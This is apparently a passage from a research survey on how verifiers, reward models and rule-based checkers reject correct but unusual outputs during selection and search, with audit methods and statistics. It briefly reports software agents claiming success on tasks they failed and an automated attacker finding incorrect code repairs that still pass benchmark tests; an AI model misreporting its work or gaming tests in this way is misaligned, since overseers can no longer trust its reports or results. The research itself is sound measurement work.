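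Auditors are more likely to find valid outputs among the rejects if they sample more heavily where they expect them, but they must then weight the results. Suppose a system has rejected 100,000 outputs, and a rough automatic grouping marks 5,000 of them as unusual. The auditor checks 500 of the unusual outputs, or one in 10, and 500 of the other 95,000, or one in 190. Of these, 20 of the unusual outputs and 5 of the others turn out to be valid. That is 25 of the 1,000 checked, or 2.5%. But each valid unusual output represents 10 rejects and each of the others represents 190, so the estimated total is 20 × 10 + 5 × 190 = 1,150, or 1.15% of all rejects. The five ordinary outputs account for most of that estimate, and finding just one more would add 190. Weighting cannot correct for rejects that had no chance of being sampled.

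The auditor's judge also makes mistakes, and when valid rejects are scarce those mistakes matter a great deal. If the judge recognises a fraction s of correct outputs and wrongly passes a fraction f of incorrect ones, the corrected estimate is

v = (observed share − f) / (s − f).

With s = 0.8 and f = 0.01, finding 12 apparently valid outputs in 600 gives a corrected estimate of 1.3%, compared with a raw rate of 2%. The formula assumes s is the same for every type of output. If the judge has the same blind spot as the scorer, s could be near zero for the type in question, and finding none in 600 would not show that such outputs are absent.

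Several rejects from the same prompt also carry less information than the same number from different prompts. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 among a checker's failures on eight answers to one prompt. At that correlation, 600 rejects drawn as eight from each of 75 prompts carry about as much information as 127 independent ones, and the upper limit would rise from 0.5% to about 2.4%.

### Judging unfinished solutions

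A pruned partial solution has no final answer to check, so researchers usually use the "hard" label described earlier, which counts the partial solution as valid if any of several completions reaches the correct answer. Yu and colleagues analysed their search failures this way, with 4 completions per partial solution on GSM8K and 16 on MATH.

If each completion of a valid path succeeds with probability q, all m completions fail with probability (1 − q)^m. At q = 0.5, 16 completions almost never miss a valid path. At q = 0.02, 16 completions miss it with probability 0.72, and 4 completions miss it with probability 0.92. A model that seldom uses a method is probably also poor at completing it, so this way of labelling undercounts losses of rare but correct paths. Suppose a search prunes 20 valid paths that succeed half the time and 80 that succeed 2% of the time. With 16 completions each, the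 audit would find about 20 of the first group and 22 of the second. The two losses would look roughly equal, although the search pruned four times as many paths from the second group.

The error also affects which component is blamed for a failed search. Yu and colleagues blame the generator if, at some step, it produced no valid partial solution, and the verifier if valid ones existed but the search kept none. When 16 completions miss the only valid path, a verifier failure looks like a generator failure.

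The method can be inaccurate. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, tested it with seven completing models from the Qwen family and found that its labels matched human judgements of the steps only 61% to 67% of the time. Some of the errors were wrong steps labelled correct, because a model can repair a wrong step and still reach the correct answer.

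*SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) examined where labeling errors occur, using 3,400 human-annotated solutions and eight completions of every step from each of four models. Most of the correct steps labeled as wrong came from questions that the completing model rarely solved. This supports the predicted bias, although it concerns hard questions rather than unusual methods specifically.

Neither paper's correction would reliably fix the label of a rare but correct step. Ding and colleagues divide a step's success rate by the model's success rate on the whole question, so a step with a 5% success rate on a question the model solves 10% of the time gets 0.5. But if every completion from the step fails, the result is still zero. Xie and colleagues train a process reward model on the labels and replace a label with the model's own score when the two differ by more than a set amount. If that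 model underrates unusual steps, the correction could replace a correct label with a wrong one. Both methods are meant for cleaning up training data, where losing a few steps matters less than in an audit.

Generating more completions would help, but it would take more computing time. *Beyond the First Error* (2025) puts the time for eight completions of each of nearly a million steps at about 23,040 hours on A100 graphics processors. If only 2% of a path's completions succeed, a 95% chance of seeing at least one success requires 149 completions. At the same rate, generating that many for every step would take about 430,000 hours. An audit needs far fewer steps, and 149 completions for each of 500 pruned paths would take only around 215 hours. A stronger model could complete unusual paths more often, but it would also repair more wrong steps, so someone should read the successful completions.

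### Comparing pass@k with and without selection

Comparing success rates avoids judging each partial solution. For best-of-N, the gap between pass@N and the accuracy of the selected answers is the share of problems on which the scorer chose a wrong answer when a correct one was available. In a test by Xie and colleagues, at least one of eight samples was correct on 87.0% of MATH problems, and their reward model picked a correct one on 82.1%, so it missed an available correct answer on 4.9% of the problems.

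For search, Yu and colleagues compare the coverage of b finished solutions from the search with that of b independent attempts. In their main comparison, the search uses more computation because it generates eight candidates at every step for each one it keeps. If it still solves fewer problems than the independent attempts, pruning has removed more successes than the extra candidates added.

To check whether training has removed rare successes, it is useful to compare pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct, at large k before and after training. If a model solves one problem in 30% of its attempts and another in 2%, and training changes these rates to 90% and zero, average pass@1 rises from 16% to 45%, while average pass@256 falls from 99.7% to 50%. Only the fall in pass@256 shows that a rare success has disappeared. But a model that guesses among 50 plausible whole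 numbers also succeeds 2% of the time, so the lost successes may have been lucky guesses. Before counting a fall in pass@256 as a loss, researchers have to read the reasoning or use tasks that cannot be solved by guessing.

### Counting different correct answers

Pass@k ignores which correct answer the model gives, so a natural remedy is to count how many different correct solutions appear in K attempts. d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, call the expected count *distinct@K*. Let P be the chance that an attempt is correct, and let q_c be the share of correct attempts that belong to solution mode c. Then

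distinct@K = Σ_c [1 − (1 − P·q_c)^K].

Each term is the chance that a mode appears at least once. Because P multiplies every share, a more accurate model gets more chances to show each mode and scores higher even if its preferences among the modes haven't changed. d'Aliberti and colleagues therefore propose *pairwise correct-mode diversity* (PCMD), the chance that two randomly drawn correct answers belong to different modes:

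PCMD = 1 − Σ_c q_c².

Shares of 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05 give 0.335, and an even three-way split gives 0.667. Three imaginary models show how the measures differ:

| Correct attempts | Shares of the three modes | distinct@8 | PCMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.80, 0.15, 0.05 | 1.05 | 0.335 |
| 80% | 0.80, 0.15, 0.05 | 1.92 | 0.335 |
| 90% | 0.90, 0.08, 0.02 | 1.59 | 0.183 |

If training turned the first model into the third, distinct@8 would rise by half, but PCMD would fall by nearly half. PCMD is easier to picture when converted to 1/(1 − PCMD), the number of equally common modes that would have the same diversity. This number is 1.5 for the first two models and 1.2 for the third.

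To estimate PCMD from n correct answers, of which n_m belong to mode m, the paper uses

1 − Σ_m n_m(n_m − 1) / (n(n − 1)).

Eight correct answers split into groups of 6, 1 and 1 give a diversity estimate of 0.46. The estimate needs at least two correct answers to a prompt, so a weak model gets a score only on prompts it can solve. Training can change which prompts qualify, and this may explain part of an apparent change in diversity. d'Aliberti and colleagues require at least 20 qualifying prompts on each side of a training comparison, but the two sets may differ. An auditor could compare only the prompts that qualify on both sides, but this would drop those where selection changed the most.

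PCMD is poor at detecting the loss of very rare types. If three modes have shares of 0.5, 0.499 and 0.001, deleting the third lowers PCMD by only about 0.001. In the opening example, selection cut the rare type's share by 42%, but PCMD fell only from 0.165 to 0.100. The survival ratio is better for tracking one type, because PCMD describes the overall mix.

Both measures depend on what counts as a different mode. ModeBench, the benchmark that d'Aliberti and colleagues built for these measures, uses a program to identify modes. In its arithmetic puzzles, reordering an addition does not create a new mode. In its Python task, a mode is the list of numbers a program returns, so two programs built on different ideas count as one mode if their outputs match. When the researchers repeated their analysis with coarser definitions, most effects of their training method persisted, although the Python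 results were more sensitive to the definition. They also note that a count of modes does not measure their worth. The QD-score, which sums the best quality found in each type, is one attempt to combine count and quality.

A diversity score needs a reference as well. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, use the *collision probability*, Σ q_c², which is the chance that two answers match. They divide the model's value by that of the population it should resemble. A ratio of 2 means the model offers half as many effective choices as the population, and a ratio below 1 means it is more varied than the population. Four models compared with accepted human solutions to programming problems started with ratios between 0.74 and 1.64, so not all of them lacked diversity. In an audit of selection, the natural reference is the set of correct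 outputs before selection. The ratio in the opening example is then only 1.08, even though the rare type lost 42% of its share.

### Measuring similarity when there is no answer key

For a metaphor or a slogan, no program can decide whether two responses use the same idea. Researchers often use an *embedding model*, which converts a text into a list of numbers, or vector. They then compare two texts by cosine similarity,

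cos(a, b) = a·b / (|a||b|),

which is 1 when the vectors point the same way and near 0 when the texts have little in common.

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) report the best-known results of this kind in *Artificial Hivemind*. They gave 100 open-ended requests to over 70 language models, sampled 50 responses per request from each, and reported 25 models in detail. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's responses to the same request exceeded 0.8. The average similarity between different models' responses ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, while randomly paired responses scored 0.1 to 0.2. The 50 most similar responses to a request came from about eight different models on average. For the request "Write a metaphor about time", the paper describes two clusters of responses, one presenting time as a river and the other as a weaver.

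Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that the random pairs are too weak a baseline because they answer different requests, so any two answers on the same topic will look similar by comparison. Their baseline instead pairs responses to the same request that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.72 when a clustering algorithm separated the ideas and 0.70 when a language model did, and between 20% and 32% of the pairs exceeded 0.8. In Jiang and colleagues' data, 61% of pairs exceeded 0.8 even with a sampling method intended to increase variety. The effect therefore remains under the stricter comparison, but the share of pairs above 0.8 is only two to three times the baseline.

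They also dispute the two-cluster claim. Of the 2,150 original responses that Jiang and colleagues supplied, 90.2% used the river, 3.3% used weaving, and many other images appeared in small numbers. Selection could make this imbalance worse, because the other images do occur, but rarely. In a revised version of their paper, Jiang and colleagues say that the random pairs are not a matched baseline, and they state the two-cluster claim and their call for changes to training more cautiously. They also acknowledge that embeddings may not capture the full range of creative variation.

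Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human responses for comparison but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions. Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026), in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, instead used an existing collection of answers by volunteers and gave the same 390 prompts, in 13 languages, to 23 open-weight models. Average similarity was 0.857 between answers from the same model, 0.750 between different models and 0.657 between different people. The fair comparison is between the last two figures, which differ by 0.093, because a person, unlike a model, can't answer the same prompt 50 times afresh. The larger gap, between one model and different people, also appeared with two other embedding models and with a simple count of shared character sequences. It barely changed when the researchers cut all answers to 500 characters.

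This is good evidence that models vary less than people do on the same prompts, although most prompts had only about three human answers. More variety is not always better. Some small models looked diverse in Japanese and Basque because they wrote incoherent text.

Average similarity also barely changes when a rare idea is lost. Suppose 98 of 100 responses use the river and 2 use the thief, and that similarity averages 0.82 within an idea and 0.70 across ideas. Deleting the two thief responses raises the overall average only from 0.815 to 0.820. Embeddings can also spread out without a clear increase in the number of ideas. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked models to write as a startling poet, one measure of how many directions the embeddings occupied rose from 13.8 to 44.8. The effective number of ideas rose from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance.

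None of these similarity studies compares outputs before and after a scorer chose among them. They describe finished models, shaped by pretraining, fine-tuning and reward-based training together. To isolate the effect of selection, an auditor would have to embed the same pool of candidates before and after the scorer chose from it, and preferably label the candidates' ideas too.

### An audit in five steps

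1. Define the types before looking at any verdicts. Otherwise an auditor can draw a type around whatever the scorer happened to reject. Even with definitions fixed in advance, 20 types with 95% intervals will produce about one false alarm on average.

2. Log every candidate, including pruned partial solutions, with its score, the step at which the system dropped it and the output that won. If storage is short, keep a random fraction and record the fraction.

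3. Sample the rejects, spread over many prompts, and give the suspected types a higher but known chance of selection. Sample the accepted outputs as well, because the survival ratio needs the number of correct outputs on both sides.

4. Have a stronger and independent judge check the sample without seeing the scores. For mathematics and code this could be a proof checker or a new set of tests, and for other tasks, people with relevant expertise. Mixing in unusual outputs already known to be correct shows how often the judge itself misses them.

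5. Report each type separately: how many outputs the generator wrote, how many were correct, how many of those survived, and the survival ratio with its interval. Calculate the interval by resampling whole problems, since answers to one problem tend to fail together. For each correct output lost in best-of-N, state whether a wrong answer or another correct one took its place.

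## Audits of scorers: which correct answers they reject

Published audits of scorers cover parts of this procedure. Researchers run a scorer on outputs whose correctness they know and count the correct ones it rejects. They have sorted these rejections by problem difficulty and answer format, but hardly ever by how often the generator uses a method, so most evidence on rare outputs is indirect.

In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o and 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters as both generators and verifiers. The 4,444 problems came from 12 benchmarks in mathematics, general knowledge and natural-language reasoning. Each model attempted each problem 64 times. The researchers kept 8 of the attempts, 4 correct and 4 wrong where possible, and had every model judge them. Each verifier received the problem and the response but no reference answer, wrote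 out its reasoning, and ended with "correct" or "incorrect". For mathematics, the researchers determined which responses were correct by comparing final answers with a key. They then rechecked mismatches with other checkers and two language models so that answers would not be marked wrong for odd formatting.

Zhou and colleagues measured a problem's difficulty by the average success rate of the 15 models and divided the problems into four equal groups. Verifiers accepted a steadily larger share of correct responses from the hardest group to the easiest, in every model family and subject area. The share of wrong responses that they rejected showed no clear trend. Zhou and colleagues also chart how often GPT-4o rejected correct responses, using 5,000 correct responses per group. Gupta and Joshi, probably reading from this chart, give the rates as 49.0% in the hardest group and 0.6% in the easiest.

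The link between difficulty and rejection also appeared in two models that reason at length before giving a verdict, in a model with 235 billion parameters, and with two other prompts. It remained when the researchers estimated difficulty from how much a small model's answers disagreed with each other instead of from the answer key.

### Verifiers that trust their own wrong answer

In one of the hardest problems, Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball of each of five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, then Bob moves a random ball back. The task is to find the probability that the two bags end up with the same contents. The 15 models solved it in 7.5% of their attempts. The correct answer is 1/3, because after Alice's move two of the six balls in Bob's bag have the colour she moved. Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, gave this answer. GPT-4o, as the verifier, agreed that two of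 the six outcomes were favourable, but then wrongly gave the probability as 1/5 and rejected the response.

Zhou and colleagues found that verifiers often solve the problem themselves, compare their result with the response, and reject the response if the two differ. A verifier that gets the problem wrong can therefore reject a correct response. The researchers had GPT-4.1-mini read GPT-4o's verdicts and look for cases where GPT-4o had made a mistake in a solution or claim of its own. On hard problems, it found such a mistake in 39.1% of the verdicts that wrongly rejected a correct response.

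On multiple-choice questions, a verifier that settles on a wrong answer can do worse than a coin toss. Suppose there are three options and the verifier always chooses a wrong one. It rejects every correct response and accepts about half of the wrong ones, those that match its choice. Its accuracy is 0% on correct responses and about 50% on wrong ones, for an average of about 25%, compared with 50% for guessing. Zhou and colleagues use this calculation to explain why verifiers scored below chance on some hard reasoning problems.

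The other 61% of false negatives on hard problems need a different explanation, and some may be reasonable rejections. The study counts a response as correct if its final answer matches the key, regardless of the argument. A blind guess on a three-option question is right a third of the time, and lucky guesses make up a larger share of correct responses where real solutions are scarce. The study therefore counts a false negative even when a verifier rejects a muddled argument that happens to reach the right option.

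The answer key can also be debatable. One question includes the premise that platypuses are mammals and asks whether it follows that they are reptiles. The keyed answer is "uncertain", since no premise rules out an animal being both. Qwen2.5-72B rejected that answer in favor of "no", which many readers would also choose.

### Rare because the problem is hard

In one sense, the hardest group of problems directly tests rare outputs. Difficulty here is measured by average success rate, so correct responses to these problems are rare by definition, and GPT-4o rejected about half of them. But these responses are rare because the problems are hard, and the problems are hard for the verifier too.

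The study does not test the other kind of rarity, in which a model solves a problem easily but seldom by a particular method. The mechanism gives no reason to expect a loss there. In the geometry example from the beginning, a verifier that compares each response with its own answer would accept both the coordinate solution and the reflection if that answer is right, and reject both if it is wrong. More sampling would not help when the verifier's answer is wrong, because the error is systematic.

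A correct solution can be rare because the problem is hard or because the method is unusual. To separate the two, researchers would need correct solutions to the same problem by common and rare methods, with the final answer written the same way. If a verifier accepted the common method more often, the problem's difficulty could not explain the gap. Zhou and colleagues did not sort solutions by method.

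On problems of medium difficulty, verification accuracy rose with the verifier's own ability to solve them. On hard problems, it levelled off in mathematics and stayed flat in the other two subject areas. The best verifiers in the study solved at most about 60% of the harder mathematics problems, so the 49% figure is specific to these models and problems. A stronger verifier would find many of these problems easy but would presumably make the same kind of mistake on harder ones.

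### Rule-based checkers reject unusual formats

A rule-based checker doesn't solve the problem, so it can't reject an answer for this reason. It usually fails by rejecting a correct answer written in a way its rules don't cover. *TinyV* (2025) examined responses that one such checker, Prime Verifier, had marked incorrect on a large collection of mathematics problems, and found that 38.5% were correct. Gupta and Joshi put the number of rejected responses at 226,000, so about 87,000 were correct. Differences in language, formatting or notation caused most of these errors.

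The 38.5% is a share of the rejected responses, so it doesn't give the false negative rate, which is the share of correct responses that the checker rejected. That rate would be 28% if the checker also accepted 226,000 correct responses, and 8% if it accepted a million. Gupta and Joshi cite separate measurements for rule-based checkers, which rejected 7% to 14% of correct answers in mathematics and 42% to 65% on general science questions. In mathematics, at least 99% of the answers these checkers accepted were correct.

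Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, worked out which formats cause the rejections, using a method that needs no human judge. A program takes a reference answer, rewrites it by a rule that preserves its meaning, such as adding a full stop, and gives the result to the checker. Any rejection is then an error by construction. Xin collected 307,420 verdicts on variants of 4,990 answers from four checker configurations, two of which belong to the same library, Math-Verify:

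| Checker | Equivalent rewrites accepted | Largest source of failures |
|---|---|---|
| String comparison, from DeepSeek-Math | 95.2% | Spaces and punctuation (50%) |
| String, then numerical, then symbolic comparison | 87.3% | Unreduced forms (52%) |
| Math-Verify, reading LaTeX formulas | 79.9% | Spaces and punctuation (93%) |
| Math-Verify, reading plain expressions | 53.8% | Spaces and punctuation (74%) |

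The two Math-Verify configurations disagreed on half of the pairs. The second checker in the table rejected none of the rewrites it could process; all its failures were crashes or similar breakdowns. Xin scored each checker only on the formats it is said to support, so the inputs differ somewhat between checkers, although Xin calls them identical. About 2,000 of the reference answers were artificial. Without them, acceptance rates range from 57.5% to 88.3%, and the top two checkers swap ranks.

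A scorer can do well overall and still be weak on one format. String comparison has the best score in the table, but it made systematic errors, rejecting 35% of rewritten square roots and 25% of the rewrites between fractions and decimals.

These checkers reject correct answers written in an unusual form, regardless of the reasoning behind them. In the geometry example, the checker compares only the final answer, so it would reject the coordinate solution if that ended in "12." and accept the reflection solution if that ended in "12". Developers can prevent many of these rejections by stripping spaces and punctuation before the comparison. The acceptance rates don't estimate how many correct answers a real system loses, because, as Xin notes, models do not write all these variants equally often.

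The method used to solve a problem can affect the form of the answer, though. The half-angle formula gives the cosine of 15° as √(2 + √3)/2, while the formula for the difference of two angles gives (√6 + √2)/4. These are equal, but a checker that only compares strings will accept only the one that matches the answer key. If a rare method tends to produce a rare form, rejecting that form also filters out the method. Neither audit measured how often this happens.

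### Learned scorers mostly err towards accepting

Some learned scorers reject many correct answers. In one test that Gupta and Joshi cite, the reward model AceMath-7B-RM rejected 39.2% of correct responses and accepted 2.0% of wrong ones. In another, on MATH-500, a language-model verifier rejected 16.2% of correct responses and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones.

If a third of the generator's outputs are correct, then by the ceiling formula from the theory section, an accepted answer would be right about 94% of the time with the first scorer and 55% with the second, even though the first discards more than twice as many correct answers. The comparison is rough because the wrong responses in the first test were deliberately corrupted and may have been easy to spot. The reward model's rejection rate also depends on the threshold the testers set, and best-of-N doesn't use a threshold.

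The second pattern is more common. *Hard2Verify* (2025) tested how well 29 models check individual steps in model-written solutions to very hard mathematics problems. The weaker verifiers marked nearly every step as correct. Some models that scored above 60% on ProcessBench, an older test of the same skill, scored below 20% on Hard2Verify.

Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *OSReward*, found the same leniency outside mathematics. They had 27 models judge whether software agents had completed tasks on computers and phones, and compared the verdicts with human labels for 1,019 runs. The models typically erred by accepting runs in which the agent announced success but had failed. They rejected successful runs far less often. On a subset of 284 hard cases, the average judge was right 52% of the time.

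Process reward models show the same tendency, with exceptions. Agrawal and colleagues report how often five models accept correct steps (the true-positive rate) and reject wrong ones (the true-negative rate) on PRMBench, a benchmark of reasoning steps. The last column adds the ratio a/(1 − b) from the theory section, the false-positive rate divided by the true-positive rate. A lower ratio is better for accuracy.

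| Model | Correct steps accepted | Wrong steps rejected | a/(1 − b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReasonEval-7B | 95.5% | 21.2% | 0.83 |
| Qwen-PRM-7B | 95.4% | 30.7% | 0.73 |
| ThinkPRM-7B | 83.3% | 50.9% | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o | 82.9% | 58.2% | 0.50 |
| GenPRM-7B | 52.3% | 73.9% | 0.50 |

Agrawal and colleagues attribute the leniency partly to the training data. In PRM800K, the human-labelled set that Lightman and colleagues built, 73.1% of the steps are correct, although only 14.2% of the solutions are correct throughout. A model that learns to label one step at a time is therefore trained mostly on correct ones.

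GenPRM-7B and GPT-4o have almost the same ratio, so the steps they accept would be about equally accurate. But GenPRM-7B rejects 48% of correct steps, while GPT-4o rejects 17%. A search that discards every rejected step would therefore lose far more correct solutions with GenPRM-7B, and a developer who compared the scorers only by the accuracy of the steps they accept would miss this difference.

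A lenient scorer does not necessarily protect rare correct outputs either. ReasonEval-7B rejects only 4.5% of correct steps, but these could include most of the unusual ones. If a scorer also accepts most wrong outputs, a rare correct one passes but still has to compete with them. Gupta and Joshi also report that verifiers trained for the task are more accurate than general language models but miss valid variants of an answer.

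Adding a second model as a judge may not recover correct answers that the first one missed. Gupta and Joshi cite a test in which nine leading models, used as judges, made such similar errors that their combined votes were equivalent to only about two independent votes.

### A preference for familiar text

Wrong solutions and rigid formatting rules affect rare outputs only indirectly. A scorer that gives higher scores to familiar text would mark an output down for being unusual, which is closer to the question of whether selection filters out outputs because they are rare.

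Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, had ten open reward models score every entry in their vocabularies as a reply to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Each vocabulary had about 128,000 or 256,000 entries, depending on the model. Words that are more frequent in English tended to receive higher scores from eight of the ten models. The same was true of all ten models when the question asked for the "best" thing, and of seven when it asked for the "worst".

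Positive words are also more common in English, which could produce the same result. After the researchers controlled for how positive or negative each word is, the effect remained in five models for "greatest" and two for "best", but now appeared in eight for "worst". Christian and colleagues suggest that reward models inherit the bias from their base language models, which learned to predict common words.

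This is good evidence that word frequency can affect a reward score. It is weaker evidence about rare solutions, since the replies are single words and the questions have no correct answer. The preference for common words is also only an average. One of the ten models placed "sonder", an obscure word coined in 2012, among its highest-scoring replies.

The preference may also come from people. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report what they call *typicality bias*. According to Skobelev and colleagues' summary, annotators tend to prefer responses to which a base model (a language model before fine-tuning) assigns higher probability, even when the responses are matched on correctness. Without this matching, annotators might prefer typical responses simply because they are correct more often.

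The formula for the KL-regularised optimum shows how strongly such a bias could act in training. Suppose two responses are equally good, but raters' taste adds α log π₀(y|x) to the reward, where π₀ is the original model's probability for the response. If the first response starts out ten times as likely as the second, training to the optimum changes the odds to

10^(1 + α/β).

With β = 0.1, odds of 10 to 1 become 32 to 1 when α = 0.05 and 100 to 1 when α = 0.1. This happens even though the reward model predicts human preferences correctly. Skobelev and colleagues point out that even a perfectly estimated preference reward can preserve the bias, so more data from the same kind of raters would not remove it.

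Language models that act as judges show a similar tendency. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) reviews earlier work in which models seemed to favour their own writing but in fact preferred any text they found easy to predict. One study of creative writing found that a judge preferred a style typical of AI to the less predictable writing of people. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* concludes that post-training makes a model's own writing more predictable but barely changes what it prefers as a judge. This fits Christian and colleagues' suggestion that the preference dates from pretraining.

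Some of this preference may be justified. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* also cites evidence that text sampled to be improbable is often defective, such as findings that making a model's word choices more random increases incoherence more than novelty, and that the quality of generated text falls at both ends of the probability range. A judge that marks down improbable text will therefore often be right. To show that it undervalues rare *valid* outputs, researchers have to compare texts of equal quality, as the typicality study did for correctness.

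### When the key or the test is wrong

The standard an auditor uses to judge correctness may also contain errors. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that collected model answers marked wrong to use as deliberately bad training labels. Of these, 16.4% were right, but the answer key was incomplete or the comparison with it had failed. The survey also cites error rates of 11% for the reference solutions in HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and about 20% for the labels in PRM800K.

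When the answer key is wrong, the auditor counts a correct output as incorrect and records a false positive if the scorer accepts it. This may affect unusual outputs most, because if the key contains a mistake that most solvers make, outputs that avoid the mistake are rare.

In programming, a set of tests replaces the answer key. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, which announced a human-screened version of a benchmark of real software bugs, notes that the software environment is sometimes so hard to set up that the tests fail whatever the solution, so the benchmark may mark a valid repair as wrong. These failures lower a model's score but affect common and rare repairs alike. A test that required the original programmer's exact error message would be more selective, since it would reject every repair that worded the message differently.

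Adding tests can lead to correct repairs being rejected. Gupta and Joshi report that when language models wrote additional tests to strengthen weak ones, 61.9% of the new tests were defective and rejected the known correct repair. The new tests were meant to prevent incorrect repairs from being accepted, which is a common error. On 28.5% of a sample of SWE-bench Verified tasks, an automated attacker found a repair that was known to be incorrect but still passed.

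Formal proof benchmarks can also reject correct answers. Lean checks that a proof establishes a formal statement, but someone has to translate the original problem into that statement. An audit of five Lean benchmarks found, among other faults, statements that nobody can prove as written. A correct solution to the intended problem fails on those statements, whether the solution is common or rare.

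### What a fixed set of outputs cannot show

Most of these rates come from a fixed set of outputs, but the outputs a scorer has to judge change as the generator improves. In Zhou and colleagues' mathematics tests, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong responses from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. Weaker models more often contradict themselves or make basic arithmetic errors, while stronger models make mistakes that are consistent with the rest of the argument.

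Suppose a scorer accepts 90% of correct answers and a third of all outputs are correct. If the share of wrong outputs it rejects falls from 68% to 17%, the share of its accepted answers that are correct falls from 58% to 35%. A stronger generator would usually produce more correct outputs, which would offset some of the fall. But on problems where correct answers remain rare, the scorer would accept many more wrong answers for each correct one than before, even if its false negative rate stayed the same.

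A fixed set of outputs also contains few that are rare but correct. Zhou and colleagues' verifiers judged only 8 of each model's 64 attempts at a problem, too few to include many rarely used methods. Xin avoided this shortage by deliberately generating unusual formats. An equivalent test for methods would need correct solutions that the generator rarely produces, written by people or by a model told to avoid the standard approach.

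Even with such solutions, a rejection rate would not measure how much a system loses, because the loss also depends on the competing candidates and, in a search, on repeated scoring.

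## Search experiments: discarding partial solutions

In a guided search, the verifier rates unfinished solutions at every step, and the paths it rejects never produce an answer. To measure the resulting loss, Yu and colleagues compared step-level beam search with *repeated sampling*, in which the generator writes each complete solution independently.

They fine-tuned two models with 7 billion parameters, Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B, on the training problems of GSM8K or MATH. They built two scorers from each generator. They trained the outcome value model on 50 or 100 of the generator's own solutions to each problem, and the process reward model on a public collection of step labels. They compared coverage at equal numbers of finished solutions, from 1 to 32, which favored the search because it used more computation.

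On GSM8K, search guided by the process scorer led repeated sampling by more than 20 percentage points when each method produced one finished solution. Repeated sampling had overtaken it by 16 solutions and led by about 5 points at 32. On MATH, search guided by the outcome scorer lost its lead at 4 solutions and ended about 20 points behind. The table shows the MATH results for DeepSeekMath by difficulty, from Level 1 (easiest) to Level 5. Each number is the coverage of search minus that of repeated sampling, in percentage points.

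| Problems | Outcome scorer, 1 solution | Outcome scorer, 32 | Process scorer, 1 solution | Process scorer, 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| Level 2 | +23.0 | −6.0 | +18.9 | −24.4 |
| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| Level 4 | +17.7 | −19.3 | +13.5 | −43.8 |
| Level 5 | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |
| Level 4, absent from training | +14.1 | −25.8 | +8.1 | −46.1 |
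| Level 5, absent from training | +1.2 | −32.8 | +5.0 | −39.1 |

With the outcome scorer, the deficit at 32 solutions grows at every difficulty level, and it grows by another 6 to 9 points when the models have never trained on that level. The process scorer does worse throughout, though its largest deficits are at Level 4.

Search can have higher coverage than repeated sampling with one solution but lower coverage with many. Suppose the generator solves a problem in 10% of its attempts. Repeated sampling then has 10% coverage with one attempt and 97% with 32. Suppose also that the search has a 40% chance of keeping a good opening, and that all its finished solutions succeed or fail together because they share that opening. Its coverage is then 40% whether it produces one solution or 32.

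### Where the valid paths disappeared

To find out why searches failed, Yu and colleagues examined outcome-guided searches that kept 8 of 64 candidates at each step. Their completion test for valid paths, described earlier, misses some that the generator seldom completes. In 77% to 89% of the failed searches, depending on the model and dataset, the search discarded all the valid paths it had at some step. In the rest, the generator produced no valid path at some step. A search can fail in both ways, since one that has discarded every valid path will usually have none to extend. The shares add up to 100%, so they presumably count whichever failure came first.

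These selection failures happened most often where valid paths were a small fraction of the candidates. Chance alone would produce some of this pattern. Eight random picks from 64 candidates miss every valid path 88% of the time if only one is valid, 32% if eight are, and 0.2% if half are. The pattern therefore doesn't show that the verifier scores a path lower *because* it is rare.

The experiment measures the loss of valid paths, meaning paths that could have succeeded, whatever method they used. In the geometry problem from the beginning, a coordinate solution that avoids the common algebra mistake would be a scarce valid path, just as the reflection is.

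Generating more candidates did not solve the problem. Yu and colleagues tested the first step alone with up to 256 candidates. As the number of candidates grew, the share of problems with at least one valid candidate kept rising, but the share on which the verifier kept a valid one rose only slightly, levelled off or fell. Suppose every valid step scores higher than 90% of the invalid ones, and the search keeps eight candidates. Among 64 candidates, about six invalid steps outscore a given valid step, so the search can keep it. Among 256, about 25 invalid steps outscore it and take all eight places. The larger pool also contains more valid steps, but if they all have roughly the same score, the search discards them together. In the experiment, keeping 16 candidates narrowed the gap between the two shares but did not close it.

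### Relying less on the ranking

Yu and colleagues tested two remedies. In *stochastic selection*, the search randomly draws which partial solutions to keep, with probability proportional to exp(v/τ), where v is the verifier's score and τ is a temperature. The draw stays close to the verifier's ranking when τ is low and becomes closer to uniform as τ rises. The table shows the gain in selection accuracy, in percentage points, over keeping the eight highest-scoring partial solutions. A selection counts as accurate if it keeps at least one valid path.

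| Problems | Temperature 0.1 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1.6 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| MATH | 2.8 | 5.4 | 6.1 |
| Level 4, absent from training | 8.7 | 11.8 | 11.2 |
| Level 5, absent from training | 5.3 | 10.3 | 11.2 |

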